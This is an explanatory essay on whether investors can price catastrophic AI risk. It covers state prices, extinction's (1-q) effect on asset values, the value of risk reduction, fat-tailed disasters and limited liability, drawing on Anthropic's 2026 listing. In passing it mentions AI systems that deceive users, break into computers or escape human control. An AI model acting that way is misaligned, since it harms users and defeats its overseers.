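# Whether investors can price catastrophic AI risk

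## What does it mean for an investor to price a risk?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will do harm on the scale of a whole society or the whole human species, either because people misuse it or because it escapes their control. The companies closest to that danger are among the most valuable in the world, and investors revise their value every trading day. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbot, listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026. It ended its first day worth about $1.75 trillion, counting shares not yet outstanding, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). Its prospectus, which describes the company to potential shareholders, had mentioned "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*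 (2026). According to one argument about such companies, rational investors leave the worst of these risks out of what they pay.

The question matters because AI companies make safety promises that go beyond what the law requires, and people sometimes say that investors will enforce them because a company's shares will fall if it becomes reckless. On listing day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace the training and deployment of AI systems and to "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Investors who care only about returns will hold him to that promise only if breaking it would cost them money.

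### From possible futures to a share price

Finance theory values an asset as a set of claims, each of which pays only if a particular outcome occurs. In *Time-state Claims*, the economist William Sharpe uses the example of an apple tree that will bear 63 apples next year if the weather is good and 48 if it is bad. Owning the tree amounts to owning 63 claims to a "good weather apple" and 48 claims to a "bad weather apple", so anyone who knows the price of each kind of claim can calculate the price of the tree.

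A share works the same way, with dollars for apples. The state price is what investors pay today for one dollar delivered in one particular possible future. To value a share, list the possible futures, multiply the share's payoff in each by that future's state price, and add up the results. Queen’s University's *Uncertainty and Asset Prices* (2020), a set of lecture notes, gives the rule for two futures, and it extends to any number:

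price = q₁x₁ + q₂x₂ + q₃x₃ + …

where each q is a state price and each x a payoff.

Suppose an AI developer's shares will be worth $200 in a year if business booms, $120 if a regulator fines the company heavily, and nothing if it goes bankrupt. Suppose also that a guaranteed dollar in a year costs 95 cents today, and that investors are equally well off in all three futures. Each state price is then the probability of that future times 0.95.

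| Possible future | Probability | State price | Payoff per share | Part of today's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | 60% | $0.570 | $200 | $114.00 |
| Fine | 30% | $0.285 | $120 | $34.20 |
| Bankruptcy | 10% | $0.095 | $0 | $0.00 |
| Total | 100% | $0.950 | | $148.20 |

Without the threat of a fine, a share would also pay $200 in the middle row and would cost $171. The threat lowers the price by $22.80 before any regulator has acted, which is the $80 a fine would cost each share times the state price of $0.285. Safeguards that cost $5 a share and halved the probability of the fine, making the boom more likely by the same amount, would add $11.40 to the price. After paying for the safeguards, shareholders would be $6.40 a share better off, which gives them a selfish reason to want them.

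The bankruptcy row adds nothing to the sum, but a higher probability of bankruptcy still lowers the share price because it leaves less probability for the rows that pay. Cutting it from 10% to 5% and adding the difference to the boom would raise the price by $9.50. The payoff in bankruptcy can't fall below $0 because of limited liability, the legal rule that shareholders can lose what they invested but owe nothing more for the company's debts. The payoff is therefore the same whether the company owes its victims a billion dollars more than it has or a trillion.

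State prices are not always plain probabilities. The Queen’s University notes derive them from what people would give up now in order to have a little more later:

q = β × π × u′(c later) / u′(c now)

Here π is the probability of the future in question, β, usually a little below one, reflects the investor's impatience, and c is what the investor consumes. Marginal utility, u′(c), is the value to the investor of a little more consumption. Someone who is consuming little values an extra dollar highly, so dollars that arrive in hard times are expensive to buy in advance. In a common version of the formula, u′(c) equals 1/c^γ, where γ measures how strongly people dislike risk. With γ at 2, a 20% fall in consumption multiplies the state price by 1/0.8², or about 1.56. If the fine could come only in a slump of that size, it would take about $35.60 off the share instead of $22.80. Cochrane's *Consumption-Based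 Model and Overview* gives the general rule that, other things equal, an asset that does badly when investors feel poor sells for less than one that does badly when they feel rich.

The formula's logic is stronger than its empirical support. Cochrane (2001), in *Asset Pricing*, which contains that chapter, tested the formula on ten groups of New York-listed shares sorted by company size. The best fit required a γ of 241, and even then the errors were about as large as the differences in return he was trying to explain. He also notes that the formula gives the value of a small addition to a portfolio, whereas a venture capitalist who must take all of a project or none of it may value it quite differently. State prices require much weaker assumptions than the formula does. Dybvig and Ross (2003), in *Arbitrage, State Prices and Portfolio Theory*, present the theorem that some set of positive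 state prices fits the market as long as there is no arbitrage, meaning a trade that costs nothing, cannot lose money and might make some.

Investors have to estimate probabilities like the table's 30% and 10%, because nobody can look them up. The blog post *How do we make uncertainty usable* points out that no single company goes bankrupt often enough to yield a frequency, yet investors still include a probability of bankruptcy in the price. Discussing extinction, the Australian minister Andrew Leigh argued that the usual tools of economics suit marginal changes within a familiar range, and that economists are less at ease with enormous events whose probabilities are themselves uncertain (Australian Treasury, 2026). The two positions are compatible, because an analyst estimating one company's chance of bankruptcy can at least study other companies' bankruptcies, while there are no past human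 extinctions to study.

### What "priced in" means

A risk is priced in when today's price already reflects a deduction for it, as the $148.20 price reflects the $22.80 deduction. The idea relies on the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that the price of an asset traded in a liquid market reflects the available information. *Price Drop Damages* (2026), a paper on how courts measure harm to shareholders, treats this as the standard view in academic finance. The US Supreme Court drew on the hypothesis in Basic Inc. v. Levinson, the case at the centre of *Informational Efficiency in the Context of Securities Litigation*, when it let investors who sue over misleading statements presume that the price in an efficient market reflected all public, material information. Both the hypothesis and the presumption are starting points, so a particular price can still be wrong.

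A share price can move sharply even when investors had priced the risk correctly. In the example, the share falls from $148.20 to $114 if the regulator announces that the fine is certain, and rises to $171 if the regulator drops the case.

An unchanged share price is harder to interpret. *The Logic and Limits of Event Studies in Securities Fraud Litigation* explains that when a fraudulent statement merely confirms what a company said before, there is no reason to expect the share price to move. The same applies to honest warnings. If an AI company warns investors of a danger that its founders have described for years, and the share price doesn't move, investors may have lowered the price they would pay to account for the risk long ago, or they may never have done so.

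### Three questions that people confuse

Someone who asks whether investors price AI risk could be asking any of these:

- Do investors know of the risk?
- Does the risk lower the prices of all assets?
- Does it lower the price of the company that causes it?

We can fairly easily establish that investors know about the risk. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, brought the debate about human extinction to a mass audience, and says investors are now among those asking about it. But people can know about a danger without changing how they trade. In Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, a reporter asked Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse. "No," he said, adding that the matter did not necessarily come up in meetings. His answer is weaker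 evidence about pricing than what investors pay would be, because it concerns only what they discuss.

A risk can also lower every price at once. Cochrane writes the valuation rule as p = E(mx), where the price p is the average of m times x over possible futures. The discount factor m reflects impatience and marginal utility and is the same for all assets, while the payoff x is specific to each asset. A fear that works through m therefore affects a grocery chain as well as an AI developer. If it lowers both share prices by 10%, the developer's falls from $148.20 to $133.38 and the grocer's from $50 to $45. Investors can't avoid the loss by swapping one stock for the other, and the developer's managers learn nothing from it about their own conduct. Even if their safeguards reduced the danger for everyone, their shareholders would receive only their own company's part of the recovery.

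A deduction gives the company a reason to be safer only if it depends on what the company itself does, as the $22.80 deduction for the fine does.

Pricing a risk can also raise a share's price instead of lowering it. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), by an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, models investors who fear a singularity, meaning here a runaway advance in AI that displaces their own consumption. They buy AI shares as protection because those shares would pay off just when they were otherwise poor, and this pushes the price up. The effect requires that investors cannot buy into privately held AI businesses and that they live to spend the payoff. Chen states that an AI system generated the paper. It is best read as showing that the effect is possible, and it leaves open whether actual prices reflect it. The Axios reporting includes a cruder version of the argument, that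 more dangerous models will make companies and governments spend more on AI to defend themselves.

### A ladder of harms

"AI risk" covers harms that differ in kind as well as in size. Four rungs are enough to keep them apart.

1. Operational failure. A product breaks or misbehaves, customers lose money, and the company carries on. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the financial firm Siebert, gave Axios the example of CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company that lost a good part of its market value after it released a flawed software update.
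2. Company-ending liability. The company does more harm than it can pay for and goes under, while the rest of the economy continues. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, mentions a lawsuit in which advocacy organisations allege that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. An allegation is a long way from a ruinous judgment, but a judgment of that kind would have to begin with a claim of this sort.
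3. Survivable catastrophe. A disaster kills many people or destroys much wealth but leaves people, courts and markets working. Among the dangers in Anthropic's prospectus, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, is that bad actors use AI models to build deadly weapons.
4. Extinction. No investor is alive to receive or spend a payoff.

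Whether investors can price a harm depends on its rung, because the payoff and the state price both change between rungs. An operational failure, like the fine in the table, reduces the payoff in an otherwise ordinary year. Company-ending liability, like the bankruptcy in the table, reduces the payoff to zero, and it can fall no further however large the harm. In a survivable catastrophe, the state price changes too, because the survivors are poorer and would value an extra dollar more. In an extinction, no investor survives, so there is no marginal utility to put in the formula.

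Public debate tends to combine survivable catastrophe and extinction. Axios, for example, gives odds of 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher for "AI catastrophe" in a passage about human extinction. A combined figure is of little use for valuing a share until someone separates the odds of each outcome.

### The argument and the counterargument

The argument that investors leave extinction out of the price has four premises. Limited liability caps what shareholders can lose, so any harm beyond the value of the company falls on others. Returns are worthless if humanity dies, so investors have no reason to consider that future when deciding what to pay. The risk is non-diversifiable, meaning it hits nearly all assets together, so spreading investments does not remove it. The largest rewards go to the winner of a race, so money flows to the companies that move fastest. Together, these premises are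 supposed to show that a rational investor will pay as much for a company whose work might end humanity as for an equally profitable one whose work could not. The investor Peter Thiel sketched the second premise in a 2008 essay, which the blog Vator quotes. He asked whether it would make sense to pay any price up to $100 for a share that might be worth $10 in theory but $100 in every world where investors survive.

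The counterargument starts with losses that investors can price because they would hit the company while its investors are alive and its shares still trade. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, listed several: legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments and damage to business customers' trust. Anthropic similarly wrote in its prospectus, in a passage that Ortutay quotes, that if its models outrun its safety measures, the likely results include safety incidents, regulatory intervention and reputational harm. In L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), Trevor Noren of the investment research firm Sage Road Research said that the more immediate issue for investors was what "model misbehavior" would do to the company's ability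 to grow. On this view, investors do not have to price extinction. Systems that deceive their users or break into other people's computers would cost a developer money long before any system could kill everyone, and a developer that prevents these smaller failures to protect its share price also makes extinction less likely.

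## Why does human extinction drop out of a share's value?

The premise that returns are worthless if humanity dies can be written as a formula. Take the AI developer whose shares were worth $148.20, and add a fourth possible future, extinction, with a probability of 2%. The share pays nothing there that anyone can use. The other three futures now divide 98% of the probability between them in the same proportions as before, so each contributes 2% less, and the price falls to $145.24. From here on, q stands for the probability of extinction instead of a state price. The general result is:

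price = (1 − q) × price if extinction were impossible

The same factor applies to everything else an investor could hold. The grocer's share falls from $50 to $49, and a bond that promises a dollar in a year falls from 95 cents to 93.1 cents. Cash put aside for next year also loses 2% of its expected usefulness, because after an extinction nobody is left to sell anything. A developer share is still worth 156 of those bonds, as it was before. The only relative price that changes is that of future money against present money, which is an interest rate.

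Barro (2005), in *Rare Events and the Equity Premium*, found the same thing in a full model of asset prices. He allowed for two kinds of disaster. In one, with yearly probability p, output falls sharply but people keep their property, as in the Great Depression. The other, with yearly probability q, is the end of the world, for example through all-out nuclear war. He then worked out how much extra return investors demand each year for holding shares instead of safe assets:

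extra return = γσ² + p(e^(γb) − 1)(1 − e^(−b))

Here γ is the dislike of risk, σ² measures the economy's ordinary ups and downs, and b is the size of the fall in output, measured in logarithms. With γ at 2, a 1% yearly chance that output halves adds 1.5 percentage points to the extra return. A 1% yearly chance that the world ends adds nothing, because that chance, q, does not appear in the formula.

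Barro assumed that the end of the world is equally likely in good times and bad. That is doubtful for AI, because the systems most able to kill everyone may arrive in the same futures in which AI companies boom. If both percentage points of extinction probability were taken from the probability of the boom, the developer's share would fall to $144.40, a drop of 2.6% against the grocer's 2%. Relative prices can therefore move a little, but the developer's extra loss of 84 cents depends on when extinction happens, regardless of who causes it, so a harmless supplier whose profits peaked in the same boom would lose just as much.

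### A plan that raises both the value and the danger

Suppose interest is zero and a company pays 100 if humanity survives. Its managers are considering a plan that would raise both the payoff and the probability of extinction, such as training a more capable system sooner.

| | Payoff if humanity survives | q | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the plan | 100 | 2% | 98.0 |
| With the plan | 110 | 3% | 106.7 |

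The plan makes shareholders 8.7 better off, because the higher payoff adds 9.8 and the extra danger subtracts 1.1. An extra percentage point of ordinary bankruptcy risk would subtract the same amount. With about eight billion people alive, an extra percentage point of extinction risk means 80 million deaths on average, but the calculation counts those deaths only through the lost payoff. Shareholders would lose only if the plan raised q above about 10.9%.

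### Why the wish to live does not reach the price

Investors want to live, and most would pay heavily to stop such a plan, but refusing to buy the share does not stop it. If an investor values being alive next year at L, she can expect (1 − q) × (L + the share's payoff) from buying the share and (1 − q) × (L + the other asset's payoff) from buying something else. L has the same weight in both, so it cancels when she compares them, however large it is.

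Suppose she values her life at $10 million and owns $10,000 of the company's shares before anyone hears of the plan. The extra percentage point of risk costs her $100,000 on average. If she keeps the shares, the plan also brings her about $890. If she sells in protest, another investor collects the $890, the plan goes ahead, and she still faces the extra risk.

Economists call this a collective-action problem because nobody gains by acting alone, even though everyone would gain if all acted together. Even a large boycott would have trouble holding the price down, because the lower price would attract less worried buyers.

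The reply is weaker for an investor big enough to decide whether the plan goes ahead. A founder with most of the votes can lower q by rejecting the plan, and a financier can do so by withholding money that the company cannot raise elsewhere. Their wish to live may change what the company does, but through their power over the company rather than through the share price. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, give a reason not to rely on this. They expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to decide whether to take the gamble, and they judge from these people's public appearances and careers that they have unusually little aversion to existential risk.

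Forecasters have a similar incentive problem. Growiec and Prettner repeat a warning that estimates of human survival on Metaculus, a forecasting site, are probably too optimistic, because forecasters who wrongly predict survival won't be alive to care about their bad scores.

### What people would pay to lower the risk

The sums are much larger if we ask what people would pay to lower q itself. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from the roughly $10 million that US agencies use as the value of one life when they assess safety policies. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). He compares this with Covid-19, when Americans in effect gave up about 4% of GDP by reducing economic activity in the face of a mortality risk of about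 0.3%. He admits there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

In his model, a representative person divides income between consumption and making AI safer. The best share of income to spend on safety, s, satisfies:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when everyone spends 1% more, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption, about 180 for an average American. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 1.8%, and s is about the same. In the full baseline, Jones assumes a 1% risk over ten years, of which spending can remove at most half, and the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year. Across ten million simulations with varied assumptions, the average is 8.1%. In a third of them the best amount is zero, because the risk is small or spending does little to reduce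 it. These figures all exclude the value of future generations.

The larger figures are hard to reconcile with Jones's inputs, because he appears to count the benefit of ten years of safety work but only one year of its cost. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person at today's incomes. In the model, that spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life.

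The value of lowering the risk does not depend on that step. Cutting the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point is worth $100 to each American, or about $34 billion to all 340 million of them. Actual spending is far smaller. DT Next's *Future-proofing* (2025), a reprinted New York Times article, cites an estimate of a little over $100 million worldwide in the previous year. More money may or may not buy even that small cut, and the case for spending it depends on whether it would.

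A collective-action problem helps explain why people don't pay to reduce the risk themselves. In Jones's model, the risk depends on everyone's total spending. If every American paid $100 and the risk fell by a thousandth of a percentage point, that reduction would be worth $100 to each of them. A person who paid $100 alone would get one 340-millionth of that reduction, worth less than a millionth of a dollar to her. Jones writes that AI labs' actions clearly have "huge externalities", meaning costs that fall on people with no part in the decision, and he asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research.

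Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raised other doubts in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. He questioned whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual, which matters because the $10 million figure values individual lives. He also pointed out that most proposals for making AI safer would affect how fast companies develop it, so it may be impossible to choose a safety budget separately from the speed of development.

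Growiec and Prettner ask what a benevolent planner, an imaginary decision-maker acting for all humanity, would accept. Suppose that AI either kills everyone at once or raises economic growth to 30% a year, and that the planner discounts the future at 3% a year. The highest acceptable risk of extinction then depends almost entirely on γ:

| γ (dislike of risk) | Highest extinction risk the planner accepts |
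|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | About 0.001% |

The risk people would accept falls sharply when γ is above 1 because utility then has a ceiling. People who already live well have little to gain from becoming richer, and no amount of money can make up for the years they might lose. Jones found a similar pattern in his own earlier model, which he summarised in slides in November 2025. In that model, people would accept a 33% chance that AI kills everyone in return for much faster growth if γ is 1, but 2% or less if γ is 2 or 3, unless AI also cured major diseases.

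If nobody can halt AI, Growiec and Prettner's planner would pay to make it safe. Even with γ at 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. These numbers also depend on the assumed level of consumption at which life is no better than death. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level, which puts it at about a dollar a year. With γ at 1.5, raising it to $1,000 in the same formulas increases the risk the planner would accept from 0.28% to about 9%. The conclusion that people would pay a lot to lower q is therefore safer than any particular percentage.

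### Extinction and near-extinction

A disaster that leaves survivors affects prices very differently from extinction, because it makes an extra dollar worth more to the survivors. The table applies the earlier formula for state prices to a disaster with a 1% probability, using 2 for γ and 0.95 for impatience.

| What survivors consume, compared with today | Price today of one dollar in that future |
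|---|---|
| 100% | $0.0095 |
| 50% | $0.038 |
| 10% | $0.95 |
| 1% | $95 |
| No survivors | Undefined |

The last row does not continue the pattern, because nobody is left to value the dollar.

The risk of a disaster that people survive can therefore make a share cheaper than a bond, even when the risk of extinction would not. Suppose a share pays $100 unless a catastrophe strikes, and a bond pays $100 as long as anyone is alive to collect it. If the catastrophe is extinction, with a probability of 1%, both cost $94.05. If it is an equally likely disaster that halves consumption, the share still costs $94.05, but the bond costs $97.85.

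How sudden the break is depends on how a disaster approaches extinction. The table assumes that the investor is sure to survive. If instead only one person in a thousand survived, and survivors consumed a tenth of what they do today, an investor who cares only about her own consumption would pay about a tenth of a cent for the dollar, rather than the 95 cents she would pay if she were sure to survive. That price falls smoothly to zero as the death toll approaches 100%, and rises sharply only when many people survive with very little.

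Survivable disasters are common enough to study. Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, counted 60 falls in GDP per head of 15% or more among 35 countries over a hundred years, or about a 1.7% chance per country per year. The largest falls were 64%. In the United States between 1929 and 1932, shares lost 16.5% a year after inflation while short-term government debt gained 9.3%, so the safe asset paid off when people were poor. In Germany during the First World War, shares lost 26.4% a year and government debt lost 15.6%, because inflation eroded its value.

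A safe asset protects its owner only while somebody honours it. Barro noted in his earlier paper that a general loss of property rights affects asset prices in the same way as the end of the world. The (1 − q) rule therefore also covers disasters in which millions of people survive but nobody can enforce a property claim.

### The dispute over the worst cases

The price of a dollar in the table climbs steeply as the disaster gets worse. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2008), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman examined what happens if nobody can rule out an even worse disaster. Under his "dismal theorem", the expected loss may be infinite. The theorem depends on fat tails, which means that outcomes become less likely only slowly as they become more extreme. Weitzman argued that scientists cannot determine how badly climate change might turn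 out, and that the uncertainty remaining after they learn from the evidence keeps the tail fat.

To simplify, suppose that γ is 2 and that consumption might fall to a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. Ignoring impatience, the price of a dollar in each case is the probability of that case multiplied by marginal utility in that case.

| Consumption falls to | Marginal utility | Price if each step is half as likely as the last | Price if each step is a tenth as likely as the last |
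|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4 | 1% × 4 = 0.04 | 1% × 4 = 0.04 |
| 1/4 | 16 | 0.5% × 16 = 0.08 | 0.1% × 16 = 0.016 |
| 1/8 | 64 | 0.25% × 64 = 0.16 | 0.01% × 64 = 0.0064 |
| All further steps included | | No limit | About 0.067 |

If each step is half as likely as the last, the least likely cases matter most and the total never converges, but if each is a tenth as likely, they hardly matter.

The economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. In a draft of that reply, Nordhaus (2010) accepted that standard cost-benefit analysis fails under those conditions, and set out to examine how often they occur. The conditions concern the shape of the uncertainty and people's aversion to risk, and the total in the example is infinite only if both are met. The total is finite if the probabilities fall fast enough. It is also finite if γ is 0.5, even when each step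 is half as likely as the last. Weitzman had already answered earlier criticism in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its technicalities.

Nordhaus has the stronger argument about the infinite loss itself, which results in large part from the formula. With γ at 2, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so a poor enough life counts as worse than death, and extinction would be a smaller loss than bare survival. Growiec and Prettner avoid this by assuming that consumption never falls below subsistence. This floor ends the table after a certain number of steps and makes the total finite. But Weitzman's practical worry remains, because the total then depends heavily on where the floor is and how likely people are to reach it, and there is little evidence on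 either.

Both men asked how much society should give up to avoid a disaster. Shareholders deciding on the plan face the narrower question of what their company is worth. If the plan's extra danger is extinction, the company is worth 106.7 whether humanity's loss is finite or infinite.

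## How much of a catastrophe does limited liability keep from shareholders?

If people and courts survive a disaster, its victims can sue the company that caused it. Limited liability then caps shareholders' losses at the value of their shares.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how such a limit changes behaviour. He calls a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full for the harm it causes. Someone who owns $30,000 will treat an accident that leaves him owing $100,000 just like one that leaves him owing $30,000, because he loses $30,000 either way. Shavell's corporate example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear power plant. An accident could cost billions, but the utility has only $100 million to lose. It may therefore build a plant that isn't worth the danger and spend too little on its safety.

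In Shavell's model, taking care is costly but makes an accident less likely. The best amount of care for society is the amount that minimises:

cost of care + probability of an accident × harm

A company that is indifferent to risk and can't pay for all the harm minimises something else:

cost of care + probability of an accident × company's assets

Because the company's assets are smaller than the harm it could cause, extra care saves the company less than it saves society as a whole. Companies with more assets take more care, and a company with few enough assets takes none.

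### A large company and a small one

Suppose an AI developer is worth $1.5 trillion and has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected cost, meaning the average over possible futures, is $100 billion. Shareholders can lose no more than $1.5 trillion, so their expected loss is at most $15 billion, and other people bear at least $85 billion. If the harm were $1 trillion, the expected cost would be $10 billion, and shareholders would bear all of it, provided courts made the company pay. The table also includes a company worth $10 billion.

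| Company's value | Harm, with a 1% chance | Expected cost to everyone | Most that shareholders bear | Shareholders' part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 trillion | $10 trillion | $100 billion | $15 billion | 15% |
| $1.5 trillion | $1 trillion | $10 billion | $10 billion | 100% |
| $10 billion | $10 trillion | $100 billion | $0.1 billion | 0.1% |
| $10 billion | $1 trillion | $10 billion | $0.1 billion | 1% |

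These figures are plain averages. If the disaster also made investors poorer, higher state prices would increase the dollar amounts but not the percentages.

Suppose the larger company could halve the probability of disaster by spending $12 billion on safeguards. If the possible harm is $10 trillion, the safeguards are worth $50 billion to everyone but only $7.5 billion to shareholders, so shareholders would not want to buy them. If the harm is $1 trillion, halving its probability is worth the same $5 billion to shareholders as to everyone, so shareholders would want any safeguard that was worth its cost.

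As AI companies grow, limited liability protects their shareholders from fewer disasters. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) argues that no AI company could pay for a large enough catastrophe, and uses two past disasters for scale. Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. A company worth $10 billion could cover 8% of the damage from another Katrina. A company worth $1.5 trillion could cover all of it with about 8% of its value, so its shareholders would have strong reason to care about the risk. But the same company could cover only about 9% of the cost of another Covid-19. The premise that limited liability shields shareholders from catastrophic risk is therefore much weaker for Katrina-sized disasters than it was when these companies were small, but it remains strong for the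 worst disasters.

A developer may become 150 times more valuable because its systems can do far more, but those systems may also be able to do far more damage. If the possible harm grows as fast as the developer's value, shareholders bear the same fraction of it as before.

A company's market value also differs from the money victims could collect, so shareholders may lose heavily even when victims are underpaid. Much of an AI company's value comes from expected future profits, which a disaster might destroy. Suppose a disaster does $1 trillion of harm and drives away so many customers that a $1.5 trillion company is worth only $750 billion before any court has ruled. The victims can't recover more than $750 billion, but the shareholders may lose the full $1.5 trillion.

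### When the law asks only for reasonable care

The table assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law required. Shavell found that being judgment-proof matters less under negligence. Under strict liability, the $12 billion safeguards would cut the shareholders' expected loss from $15 billion to $7.5 billion, saving them less than the safeguards cost. Under negligence, if the law requires those safeguards, buying them removes the whole $15 billion, because a careful company owes nothing even if the disaster happens. That saving exceeds the cost, so shareholders would want the safeguards.

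The advantage ends once safeguards cost more than $15 billion. Shareholders would still refuse to spend $20 billion on safeguards worth $50 billion to society as a whole. A court must also know which safeguards to require, which may be difficult when the technology changes every few months. And a company that has met the standard owes nothing if a catastrophe still happens. In the example, the remaining 0.5% chance of $10 trillion in harm has an expected cost of $50 billion, but the negligence rule gives shareholders no reason to consider whether the system is worth building at that cost.

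Judgment-proof companies also have little reason to buy insurance. At a fair price, full cover against the $10 trillion disaster would cost the company $100 billion, and $85 billion of that would pay for harm its shareholders wouldn't otherwise bear. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines whether the law should make companies insure anyway.

### Shares as a bet on the company's assets

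Limited liability can also make risk attractive. A call option is the right to buy something at a fixed price. Its holder profits if the market price rises above the fixed price and can otherwise walk away. In the approach that Merton (1973), in *On the pricing of corporate debt*, applied to bonds, a company's shares are a call option on its assets, and the fixed price is what the company owes:

shareholders' payoff = assets − debt, or zero if the debt is larger

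The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *The 1997 Nobel Prize in Economics* (1998) likewise explains that shares are valuable only if the company can pay off its bondholders.

Suppose a company must repay $100 billion next year and can choose between two plans. The safe plan would leave it with assets of $110 billion. The risky plan would have an even chance of leaving it with $170 billion or $30 billion.

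| | Average assets | Average payoff to shareholders | Average payoff to lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe plan | $110 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| Risky plan | $100 billion | $35 billion | $65 billion |

The risky plan destroys $10 billion of value on average, yet shareholders gain $25 billion from it because lenders lose $35 billion. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) analyses conflicts like this as a source of agency costs, which arise when decision-makers have different interests from the people their decisions affect. Lenders can anticipate the conflict and charge higher interest or write limits on risk into the loan, so the owners bear much of its cost. But someone who dies in an epidemic that a terrorist designed with AI never negotiated with the developer, so they had no chance to charge it for the danger.

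Shareholders of an AI company worth far more than it owes can't gain much at its lenders' expense by taking more risk. If a company has $110 billion in assets and $100 billion in debt due in a year, and interest is zero, the standard option formula values its shares at about $11 billion when the assets' yearly volatility (how widely their value swings) is 10%, and about $22 billion when it is 40%. The lenders lose the difference. If the assets are worth $1.5 trillion, the same increase in volatility adds almost nothing to the value of the shares, because the assets would have to lose more than 93% of their value before lenders lost anything.

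Damages change this, because they act like an extra debt that falls due only after a disaster:

shareholders' payoff = assets − debt − damages, or zero if that is negative

Shareholders of a rich AI company have little to gain from ordinary business gambles, but they can still pass on the cost of a disaster whose damages exceed the company's value. Damages of $10 trillion would leave even a company with few debts owing far more than it owns.

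### Proof, subsidiaries and early exits

Shareholders can also avoid losses that the company could easily afford, because courts may never order it to pay. Their expected loss from a lawsuit is then:

probability of disaster × probability that courts hold the company liable × the smaller of the harm and the company's value

If victims of the $1 trillion disaster had only a one-in-five chance of winning in court, the $1.5 trillion company's shareholders would have an expected loss of $2 billion instead of $10 billion. Limited liability would play no part in that reduction. Causation may be hard to prove if a terrorist used several AI systems along with published research, because the victims would have to show that one developer's model made the difference. Friedman acknowledges that his own proposal, which would make AI companies jointly cover damages that one of them can't pay, would have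 little effect if courts rarely found any company liable. For mid-sized disasters, the difficulty of proof may now protect the largest AI companies more than limited liability does.

*Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, a 1991 article by the law professors Hansmann and Kraakman, describes other ways in which companies escape claims. Tobacco and hazardous-waste companies put dangerous activities into subsidiaries, separate companies that they own. A parent company normally has limited liability, like any other shareholder. If the $1.5 trillion developer put a dangerous product into a $10 billion subsidiary, and courts respected the division, the developer's shareholders would move from the top half of the first table to the bottom half. This would be harder if the danger came from the same AI model that earned most of the company's money. A subsidiary that owned the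 model would be worth nearly as much as the parent, and one that only sold access to it would leave the parent open to claims for having built it.

Borrowing can also shrink the amount at stake. In an American bankruptcy, lenders whose loans are secured on particular assets collect from those assets before victims do. A subsidiary with $10 billion of assets and $8 billion of secured loans has only $2 billion left for everyone else.

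Owners can also leave before the harm appears. When a company dissolves, American states generally keep its former shareholders liable for claims over a fixed period, commonly three to five years, but some hazards take longer to come to light. Shareholders of a listed company can leave by selling their shares, though this protects them only if the share price doesn't already reflect the danger.

Hansmann and Kraakman argue that the small number of listed companies bankrupted by lawsuits understates how much damage limited liability keeps from shareholders. If a company with $3 billion of net assets does $10 billion of damage, its victims can collect at most $3 billion and might lose in court, so they may settle for $2.5 billion, and the company survives. In the asbestos cases, claims did exceed companies' assets. Eleven major asbestos companies had gone bankrupt since 1982. A trust holding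 $1.7 billion, most of the value of the manufacturer Johns-Manville, ran out of money after settling about 25,000 of more than 140,000 claims. Estimates put the remaining claims at $6 billion.

### Sending the rest of the bill to shareholders

Hansmann and Kraakman proposed ending limited liability for torts, which are wrongs such as carelessly injuring a stranger. Shareholders would pay whatever damages the company couldn't, in proportion to their holdings. Lenders would still have no claim on shareholders, because lenders can bargain over risk in advance. If a hotel fire left $200 million of damages unpaid, an investor with 5% of the hotel company's shares would owe $10 million. Under the rule that usually applies to partnerships, she might owe all $200 million if the other owners had no money.

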